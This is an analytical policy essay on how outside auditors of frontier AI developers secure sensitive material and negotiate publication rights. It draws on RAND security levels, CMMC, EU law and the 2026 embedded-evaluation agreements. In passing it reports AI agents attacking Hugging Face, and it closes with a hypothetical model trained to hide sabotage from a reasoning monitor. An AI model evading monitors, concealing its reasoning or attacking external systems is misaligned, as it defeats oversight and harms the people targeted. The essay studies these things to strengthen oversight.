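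A security test strict enough to protect model weights would make the university group pay for guarded rooms and isolated computers to protect answers that anyone with an account can get. The public would lose an independent study, and the developer's secrets would be no safer. A moderately strict test would still be too expensive for the university group and too weak to protect the weights.

### Why the weakest holder matters

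Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of leaking a particular secret in a year, and three auditors with copies have a 5% chance each. If these risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 84%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 16%, eight times the developer's own risk.

| Developer's chance | Auditors' chances | Chance of at least one leak |
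|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 16% |
| 0% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 5%, 1%, 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 5% |

Perfect security at the developer would barely reduce the total risk, because the auditors create most of it. When two auditors have already improved their security, the remaining weak one accounts for more than half of the total risk.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a leak rate for AI auditors. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. We can't calculate a leak rate from that count without knowing how many third parties those companies dealt with.

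Their main example is also poor evidence that reviewers betray their clients. They write that an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. US prosecutors instead said that the hacker was a former Amazon engineer who had built a tool to scan for misconfigured accounts. The case does show what someone with expert knowledge can do.

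The independence assumption is doubtful too. Auditors may use the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. That would make simultaneous leaks more likely but reduce the chance of at least one leak, because the leaks would fall in fewer years. If the individual chances in the table's top row are right, the chance of at least one leak is between 5%, if the leaks overlap as much as possible, and 17%, if no two happen in the same year.

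A bigger problem is that attackers choose their targets, so a spy who finds the developer too well protected may turn to an auditor that holds the same file. An auditor's 5% chance of a leak could therefore rise as the developer's security improves. The calculation also treats all leaks as equally harmful, although a 5% chance of losing old test scores matters far less than a 1% chance of losing the weights.

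### RAND's five security levels

How much protection an auditor needs depends on whom it is protecting the material from. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines a scale of security levels. Each level describes a system that would probably stop attackers of a certain strength.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly what they can spend |
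|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

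The attackers that SL5 is meant to stop can spend a million times as much as those that SL1 is meant to stop. RAND judged that SL5 would take years to develop and need help from national security agencies.

RAND designed the scale for developers protecting their weights, so applying it to auditors takes some care. One of RAND's main recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is a reason not to give auditors copies at all. The scale is still useful for other material auditors hold. For example, a list of unfixed weaknesses might attract a criminal gang, so SL3 would be a reasonable target for an auditor that holds such a list.

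### RUSI's controls

Hurel and colleagues list practical protections against most of the security risks they identify. They divide these protections into technical controls built into computer systems, procedural controls on how people work, and contractual controls that the parties agree in writing. The table gives examples.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Systems that don't allow files to be exported | Screened staff, logged sessions, rules for storing transcripts | Destruction of data after the audit |
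| Capability reconstruction | Connections limited to the agreed task | Access only for people who need it | Ban on collecting answers for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated systems for fine-tuning | Limited time for testing | Agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that stop data from leaving | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware keys, minimum necessary permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
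| Access that lasts too long | Logins that expire automatically | Checklist for closing accounts | Fixed end date |

The controls work best together. A contract can require an auditor to stop using a model on 30 June, but an old login would still work in July unless it expired automatically or somebody closed it. Automatic expiry, however, does not delete the transcripts the auditor has already saved.

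Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, while developers and auditors share most of the others. This makes sense for material on the developer's servers, but it leaves the auditor's own laptops, email and storage uncovered, because the developer doesn't run them. The assessment before access therefore has to cover these systems, but the paper leaves the assessment's content and pass mark to future standards.

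An assessor would learn more by following the material through the auditor's organisation than by reading a written security policy. The assessor might check where a test transcript goes after an evaluator saves it, who can open it, whether it is backed up, and how the auditor would delete it. The assessor could then try to reach the transcript from an ordinary employee's account.

### Vetting and clean teams

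Good computer security can't stop an authorised person from repeating what they have read. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers much as a company vets its recruits. Vetting can reveal a false CV, a serious conflict of interest or a record of fraud, but not whether someone with a clean record will later be careless or accept a bribe.

Vetting could also be unfair. A developer that vetted an auditor's staff itself could reject someone for having criticised the company. Brundage and colleagues also note that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. An independent vetting body could apply published criteria and tell the developer only whether each person passed. Rejected evaluators should be able to find out why and appeal.

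A clean team limits how many people know a secret. When companies are considering a merger, they use one to let a few people see both companies' confidential information, such as prices. Those people take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict, and their colleagues receive only totals or conclusions.

Take the biological weapons filter that a developer trained only on English prompts. If two of ten auditors read the training method, they can tell the other eight to test other languages without revealing the method. All ten can do their work, but only those two know enough to help a rival copy the filter.

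A clean team makes it harder for colleagues to check each other's work. If only two members of a ten-person audit team see the training method and they misunderstand it, the other eight might never notice. At least two people should therefore see any material that supports an important conclusion, even though this slightly increases the risk of a leak.

Homewood and colleagues recommend an audit trail of which files each person opened, along with separate duties and permissions for each reviewer. If a secret got out, the developer could use the trail to narrow down where it came from. The trail might also deter a dishonest evaluator, but it wouldn't show what anyone had disclosed in conversation.

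### An illustrative four-tier standard

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tiers of access for a developer's internal auditors. Generalists read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators see weights, security incidents and the results of dangerous tests only in a clean room, with no outside connection and no way to export data.

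Outside auditors handle a wider range of material on their own computers, so they would need more tiers. The illustrative table below combines Gomez's approach with RAND's levels and RUSI's controls.

| Tier | Material | Target | Main controls | Proof before access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public outputs and documents | SL1 | Strong logins, software updates, plan for reporting weaknesses | Short self-declaration |
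| 2 | Unpublished policies, test summaries, early access to a model with its safeguards | SL2 | Confidentiality agreement, managed laptops, logins that expire, breach reporting | Independent review of the auditor's security |
| 3 | Training methods, unfixed weaknesses, sensitive personal data | SL3 | Vetted clean team, isolated computers, logged access, deletion deadline | Independent review plus a simulated attack |
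| 4 | Weights and unmitigated models | SL4 or higher | No copies at the auditor, supervised or sealed access, strict limits on queries | Tests of the facility, the connection and the people who use them |

Tier 1 should stay open to almost anyone. A student who studies a public chatbot shouldn't need a certificate, because criminals can get the same access without one. The only special requirement is a plan for what to do if the student finds something dangerous.

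Material can move between tiers. An auditor that begins with public outputs may discover a prompt that makes the model give detailed instructions for building a weapon. The log of that test then belongs in Tier 3 until the developer has fixed the weakness. An auditor without Tier 3 protections could stop testing, report the prompt through a secure channel and delete its copy. The standard should also allow material to move down, because a training method that a rival has since published no longer needs to be kept on isolated computers.

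Items that are harmless on their own can also add up to a serious secret. For example, fifty test summaries could together show which training methods a developer had tried and abandoned. The auditor should therefore decide which tier applies based on everything it holds.

Tier 4 bars auditors from keeping copies of the model because a developer can cancel a stolen login but can't recall a stolen copy. Time and query limits would reduce what a thief could do with the login. Gomez and colleagues give a precedent from 2025, when Apollo's access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini was rate-limited.

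An auditor can sometimes choose a lower security tier by asking a narrower question. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for checking whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues point out that METR worked from documents, without the weights. It could judge whether the method was sound but could not confirm the results itself.

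### Schemes that already assess outsiders

The closest precedent is the US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. It has three levels:

- **Level 1** has 15 basic requirements. Contractors assess themselves every year.
- **Level 2** has 110 requirements. For many contracts, an independent organisation must assess the contractor every three years.
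- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements to protect against more capable attackers, and government staff carry out the assessment.

The organisations that assess Level 2 contractors see detailed evidence of the contractors' weaknesses, so government staff first assess those organisations against the Level 2 requirements. Their assessors also undergo background checks. After an assessment, the contractor keeps the evidence and the assessor files only hashes of it, which can later show whether the evidence has changed. AI auditors could use the same method for a developer's test records.

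The EU's Digital Services Act scales security requirements to the data requested. Researchers who want non-public data from very large online platforms to study risks to society must show that they can meet that data's security and confidentiality needs. A request for total numbers of deleted posts can therefore come with lighter conditions than one for private user records. A national authority decides whether the researchers qualify. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must propose another way of providing data.

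ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures companies use to manage AI. It covers matters such as the certifier's competence and impartiality. It builds on a general standard that requires certifiers to have legally enforceable agreements to keep what they learn confidential, but it doesn't require stronger security for more dangerous material.

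SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on how a company protects information. A Type 1 report covers the design of the protections on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. The company decides which systems the report covers and whether to include confidentiality as a separate topic. An AI auditor could therefore have a good SOC 2 report that doesn't cover its researchers' laptops.

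| Scheme | What it checks | What it doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Whether contractors and their assessors have specific protections | Skill at auditing AI, or protection designed for model weights |
| Digital Services Act | Whether researchers' protections suit the data in one request | The researchers' security for other projects |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether certifiers are competent, impartial and follow proper procedures | Whether an AI model is safe, or whether the certifier could stop a state attacker |
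| SOC 2 | Whether protections meet general criteria in the systems the company chose | Other systems, or security against a stated level of attacker |

CMMC is the best model for assessing auditors, and the Digital Services Act is the best model for matching protection to the material. SOC 2 could provide some of the evidence for Tier 2, if someone checks which systems the report covers. ISO/IEC 42006 would help more with an auditor's competence than with its ability to keep secrets.

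### What current rules require

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate and effective cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. It is less clear whether the article covers an auditor that a developer hires voluntarily.

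Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so. The experts may get access through an ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. The criteria for appointing them cover expertise, independence from AI developers, and the ability to work carefully and objectively, but not a particular level of security. An expert could therefore qualify to inspect source code without having a secure system to keep it on, unless the Commission provided one.

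The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring auditors to pass a security test before they get access. An external evaluator counts as adequately qualified only if it has relevant expertise and "appropriate" information security, and agrees to protect any confidential commercial information it receives. "Appropriate" allows for stricter security when the information is more sensitive, but the Code doesn't specify how much security each level of sensitivity requires, so developers and auditors can disagree about what is enough.

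This disagreement matters because, under the Code, a developer that searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, although it must take the added uncertainty into account. A developer could therefore avoid an independent evaluation by setting unreasonably high security requirements, while appearing to follow the Code. A published scale would make that harder.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed the quality of auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. As introduced, neither bill required auditors to have stronger security if they held more sensitive material.

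The AI Evaluator Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues cite it for its rules on independence, conflicts of interest and agreements about how auditors may use their access. They want these agreements to set clear liability for breaches, backed by professional and sometimes legal penalties. Such penalties would encourage care, but a small auditor could never pay for the harm that stolen weights might cause, so penalties can't replace a security check before the auditor gets access.

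As of May 2026, there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models, according to Hurel and colleagues. Auditors could be legally required to keep secrets without having to meet any agreed level of security before receiving them.

### The cost to small auditors

A small auditor has to spread the cost of security over a few contracts. Suppose adequate protection costs $200,000 a year and each audit brings in $300,000, the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the simplest frontier audits. Security would take a third of an auditor's income if it had two contracts a year, and about 3% if it had twenty. The $200,000 figure is invented because reliable estimates of AI auditors' security costs don't exist.

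CMMC gives some idea of what it costs just to prove compliance. The US defence department estimated that an independent Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, including yearly confirmations. That figure excludes the cost of the protections themselves, because the department expected contractors to have them already.

High costs could push academics and civil society groups out of auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the EU needs such groups among its auditors. It recommends confidentiality clauses to protect companies' secrets and "safe harbour" clauses to protect auditors. A safe harbour for honest mistakes could stop a single error from bankrupting a university group, but extending it to deliberate leaks would undermine the confidentiality clauses. Brundage and colleagues would give such protection only to auditors that follow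 established good practice. That condition would also reward auditors that meet the requirements of their security tier.

Tiers greatly reduce the cost problem, because much useful research needs only public outputs. But a small group with an original idea for testing an unmitigated model would still face the highest costs, even if it needed the model for only a week. Developers could lend such a group secure laptops, or the group could work with a larger auditor that already had the necessary protections. The larger auditor would then need to bind its smaller partner to the same duties by contract.

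### Shared facilities and funding

A shared secure facility would let several small auditors use protections that none could afford alone. Academics already work this way with other sensitive data. The UK's Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers analyse confidential records in a secure system and checks their results before release. Some British universities have small secure rooms for this kind of work.

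In the leak example, replacing three poorly protected auditors' copies with one shared facility could cut the chance of at least one leak from 16% to about 3%, if the developer had a 2% chance of a leak and the facility had a 1% chance. This assumes that the auditors take nothing sensitive away with them. Like an auditor with several clients, the facility should keep each developer's material separate, and it should delete the material after the audit.

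One way to cover these costs is a common fund for assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into such a fund and that the Frontier Model Forum help start it. A small auditor would then depend less on any one client. But if the Forum also decided who received the money, the industry as a whole could still withhold it from critics.

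A compulsory levy on developers would avoid this problem if an independent body spent the money. The United States funds supervision of financial auditors in a similar way, through mandatory fees on public companies. General taxation would make auditors less dependent on the industry, but their funding could change with each government. Whoever pays, the fund should cover security as well as testing. Otherwise, small auditors may win grants for research that they can't afford to do safely.

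### What a certificate can't prove

In September 2013, assessors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Within about three months, hackers had stolen the details of some 40 million payment cards. They got in with a login stolen from a small contractor that serviced Target's refrigeration and heating systems and had only limited access.

A certificate shows that an assessor found certain protections in place at a certain time. It is some evidence of good security, since an organisation that can't list its own computers is unlikely to protect them well, but it is weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail. It can do harm if a developer relies on it and stops checking what the auditor is doing.

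A simulated attack provides better evidence for Tiers 3 and 4. The assessor might give specialists two weeks to steal a harmless file that the auditor stores the same way as real secrets. If they succeeded, the test would reveal a problem before any real material was lost, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove that nobody could steal the file. The assessor should repeat the test after major changes, such as a move to a new storage system.

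Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer's safety certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level when the conditions behind it change. The same idea would suit an auditor's security certificate. If a ten-person auditor lost its only security specialist, for example, its Tier 3 status could be suspended until it found a replacement.

### Levels that no auditor can reach yet

No auditor could currently meet an SL5 standard for weights. RAND thought even developers would need years and government help to reach it. Requiring SL5 in every case could therefore prevent the audits that matter most.

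The simplest approach is for auditors to work in a facility that the developer already protects, rather than hold the weights themselves. This adds much less risk than creating a second copy. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, Gomez and colleagues suggest a high-security room at the developer's headquarters. The auditor would still need to protect its staff and notes, but its office wouldn't have to withstand an attack by a major state.

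Holding an auditor to a far higher standard than the developer also has little benefit. If the developer has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year, and an auditor with a copy has a 1% chance, the total risk is 10.9%. Cutting the auditor's chance to 0.1% would reduce the total only to about 10.1%, so the same money would usually do more good at the developer. The auditor would still have to meet a minimum standard, even if the developer's security is weak.

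### Who should set and check the standard

Developers know best what their secrets are worth, so they should help decide which tier each kind of material belongs in. But they also have reasons to exaggerate the danger. A developer could demand SL4 protection for an embarrassing test summary, knowing that its harshest critic could meet only SL2. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict access policies can concentrate power and stifle critical research.

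A fair standard would therefore limit developers as well as auditors. Once an auditor had passed the assessment for a tier, a developer couldn't refuse it material in that tier on general security grounds. The developer could still object over a specific new problem, such as a recent break-in at the auditor, and an independent mediator would settle the dispute quickly. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason.

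Several kinds of organisation could carry out the assessments:

| Assessor | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows what needs protecting | Can exclude its critics |
| An industry body | One assessment could serve several developers | Developers may still control the bar |
| A commercial certifier | Already has staff and methods | Depends on fees from the auditors it assesses |
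| A government agency | Knows how hostile states attack | May favour its own testers or exclude foreign auditors |
| An independent public-interest body | Can answer to both sides | Somebody would have to create and fund it |

Brundage and colleagues favour an independent "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Casper and colleagues note that the board requires all registered auditors to follow common standards. The AI body would write its own standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

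Such a body would need people who know how to break into computer systems as well as people who understand AI. It could hire commercial firms to run simulated attacks, as long as it chose and paid them itself. It would also have to protect its own files, since a list of every AI auditor's security weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. CMMC's rule that assessors must first pass an assessment should apply to this body too, with government security specialists checking its systems before it receives its first report.

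## Who decides what an auditor may publish

An auditor could pass every security test and still not be allowed to publish its findings. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". These levels limit who can learn a secret, but whether METR may announce that a developer's safeguard failed depends on its contract with the developer. A developer may ask for terms that protect its reputation as well as its secrets.

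### The control that developers sought

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

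Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

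These replies narrow the dispute but do not refute the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports, and OpenAI did not specify what it considers confidential.

Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, and their effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". The auditor can still report that a safeguard failed if the term covers only training code and unreleased designs, but the developer can block the whole report if it covers everything the auditor learns on the developer's premises.

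### Staff observers and a bar on working for rivals

One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the companies also discussed having developers' employees watch embedded evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

An observer probably adds little protection. They might notice an evaluator opening files unrelated to the audit or photographing a screen, but company laptops can already record which files an evaluator opens.

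A developer's observers do the most harm in interviews. An engineer who thinks managers ignored a warning is unlikely to say so in front of a colleague those managers sent. The observer also learns what the evaluators suspect, which gives the developer time to prepare an answer. A sensible compromise would allow observers when evaluators read source code but not when they interview staff.

The bar on simultaneous work addresses a more serious risk, that evaluators will take what they remember to a rival. How much the bar would reduce independence depends on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations, and the report of the talks does not make this clear.

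METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). If the bar applied to individuals, METR would need 12 people to keep separate teams of six at two developers, which is manageable, but 30 people for five developers, which would be difficult.

A bar on whole organisations would do much more damage. An auditor would depend on one developer for all its embedded work, so a dispute over an unfavourable report could end that work. The auditor also couldn't compare companies, for example by reporting that one company's monitoring missed twice as many incidents as another's. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the talks evidently did not lead to an organisation-wide bar for METR.

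OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Barring individual staff from joining a rival's audit until a few months after their current one ends would protect most short-lived secrets without tying the whole audit organization to one client.

### How the talks ended

By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators. Its agreement with METR, announced a week later, gives Anthropic no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this arrangement as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

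OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, sets out the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms.

| Evaluator | Does it need approval to publish? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio | Yes | Narrow investigations |
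| Anthropic's second tier | No | Redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic's third tier, METR | No | Similar to the second tier |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No, it has editorial control | Redactions of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not for its conclusions | Redactions of confidential information, and restrictions on using what employees say |

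Anthropic's first tier gives new evaluators the least freedom. Anthropic can reasonably want to see whether a new evaluator understands its systems, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review, which covers chemical and biological weapons.

Transluce will examine at least one internal-only OpenAI model but can publish results only on released ones. This restriction affects the evidence the public may most need. Apollo has argued that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before outsiders usually receive a model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI to fix a problem, but it is a weak substitute for an outside regulator because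 it belongs to the organisation being examined.

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. If OpenAI had kept no logs and declined to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also makes a developer's mistakes harder to expose when the developer keeps poor records.

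Apollo Research and Transluce both kept the right to explain the conditions they worked under, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo also can't be made to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether an evaluator found no problem or was unable to look for one.

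Editorial control over a report is of little use to an auditor that can't see the evidence it needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI still has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's terms support the objection, since OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

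The first publications after the October talks are more encouraging. On 22 October, METR announced that a three-week test by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. On 5 November, it published a review of Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. NPR reported that this review raised concern about how close companies were to AI that could build more powerful AI by itself. So METR was able to publish uncomfortable findings about both companies, though outsiders can't tell what it had to leave out.

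### Edits to the Hugging Face report

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to Reuters, they told readers that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

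This isn't evidence that OpenAI changed a conclusion, but emphasis can matter almost as much. If a monitor first noticed an attack on the third day of that attack, an auditor could truthfully write either that the monitor caught it or that the monitor missed it for two days. A hurried reader would draw opposite lessons from the two statements.

METR has described similar pressure in its work on the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It sent participating companies a draft a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, but its need for good relations with them still affected which redactions it challenged. The report omitted some supporting details without an explicit note, so readers couldn't tell that anything was missing.

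Even an auditor with a contractual right to publish may withhold findings to protect its access to the developer's next model. Independently funded auditors face the same pressure, including METR, which doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. A fixed-term agreement that the developer couldn't cancel over an unfavourable report would help more. A law requiring audits would go further, since developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting auditors.

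### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. Citing the Wall Street Journal, AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had often written publicly about AI safety.

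OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to the Journal's report, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* summarises. The reports identify neither the material nor the organisation. Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, but the Journal didn't link that work to his dismissal.

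Balesni and Korbak, however, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The three also published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

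OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It declined to discuss the details.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule on handling information by giving an evaluator information they need. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the three shared and with whom.

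The case may discourage other employees from talking to auditors even if OpenAI acted properly. A developer could reassure staff by publishing a clear rule on what they may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. The rule would also help the developer, because employees would have less reason to share sensitive material through personal accounts.

### The case for each side

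Developers can point out that publication is irreversible. An auditor may not realise that an ordinary-looking sentence would reveal to a rival which training method worked. The auditor may also misread a log, and a review before publication gives the developer a chance to correct the error. Some findings would help attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. These are good reasons to let the developer see a draft, remove narrow technical details and, in some cases, ask for a delay.

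Trade secret, privacy and security risks don't justify giving the developer control over an auditor's conclusions. The public wants an outside auditor because the developer has an interest in the result, and that interest is unusually large when the developer hopes to sell shares at a valuation of a trillion dollars or more. If the developer can choose which findings appear, readers have little reason to trust the audit more than the developer's own safety report.

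Auditors also negotiate from a weak position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". No agreed standards set what an evaluator's report must include or may leave out. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days but received four, which it disclosed under the AEF-1 standard.

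In September, evaluators published an open letter calling for the same minimum terms for everyone: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. A shared minimum is meant to strengthen evaluators' position by making it harder for a developer to choose the evaluator that accepts the weakest terms. But the letter isn't binding, and a developer can still turn to a firm that hasn't signed.

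### Redaction rules in law

Lawmakers have had to balance secrecy and disclosure in rules for developers' own safety documents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier AI, while the EU Code of Practice is voluntary. New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's model more closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table shows the version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 because it took a different approach, but developers may not have to follow that version.

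| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, information that other laws control | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No explicit duty | No explicit duty in the published summary |
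| Who can see the full text? | The developer must keep it for five years, but no regulator automatically receives it | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request, subject to federal law | The EU's AI Office, subject to national security laws |

California's rule is the most useful to the public because readers at least learn what kind of information is missing and why. The EU Code is better for oversight because the AI Office can check whether the missing text changes the conclusion. Combining the two would be stronger than using either alone.

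None of the three gives an auditor a general right to publish, so for most audits the contract still determines what can be published. The three mainly cover what developers write about themselves. Under the Code, developers should include available reports from outside evaluators in what they send the AI Office, while respecting confidentiality and letting evaluators control the publication of their findings.

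In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI companies' safety. One creates a framework for these organisations and the other creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CNBC. A state that registers auditors could also require their contracts to let them publish certain findings without the developer's approval.

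### One finding under four arrangements

Suppose a developer uses a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. An auditor plants 100 sabotage attempts, and the monitor misses 30. It misses only 5 when the auditor tests a similar model that the developer trained differently. The cause is a secret training method that rewards the model for harmless-looking reasoning, so the model has learned to leave signs of sabotage out of what it writes.

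The auditor wants to publish the failure rate, the cause and an explanation of the method. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the failure rate. The explanation could reveal a valuable trade secret, but it could also help other developers avoid the same mistake.

A developer veto protects trade secrets by letting the developer block the report, but readers then can't distinguish a failed safeguard from an audit that never happened. It also makes favourable reports from other audits hard to trust. If three audits in ten find a serious failure and developers block two of those three reports, the public sees eight reports, one of which describes a serious failure. The apparent failure rate is then 12.5% instead of 30%.

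Under **time-limited review**, the developer gets 30 days to correct mistakes and start repairs, after which the auditor may publish. This prevents endless delay and works well if the developer can fix the monitor in three weeks. If it has to retrain the model, 30 days may be too short, so the contract could allow one extension for a specific danger. But the training method will still be a trade secret after the deadline, so a time limit alone will either expose it or let the developer keep part of the report hidden.

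One option is to publish the report with marked redactions and send the full text to a regulator. The public learns that the monitor missed 30 attempts and that the developer has removed a description of the cause as a trade secret. The regulator can read that description, check that the developer redacted it honestly and ask whether the developer plans to use the method again. This protects the secret and still warns the public, but it requires a regulator with technical staff, secure computers and the power to act. Without that power, an official may learn about a serious danger and be unable to act on it or disclose it.

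A **neutral arbiter** is an independent expert who reads both sides' versions and decides what to publish. The arbiter can also suggest wording that is more useful than a redacted paragraph. For example, the report could say that "a feature of training made the model's written reasoning less reliable", which would warn other developers without revealing the feature. But one more person would then know the secret, and a slow arbiter could delay the report as effectively as a veto. The developer also shouldn't be the only party that chooses or pays the arbiter.

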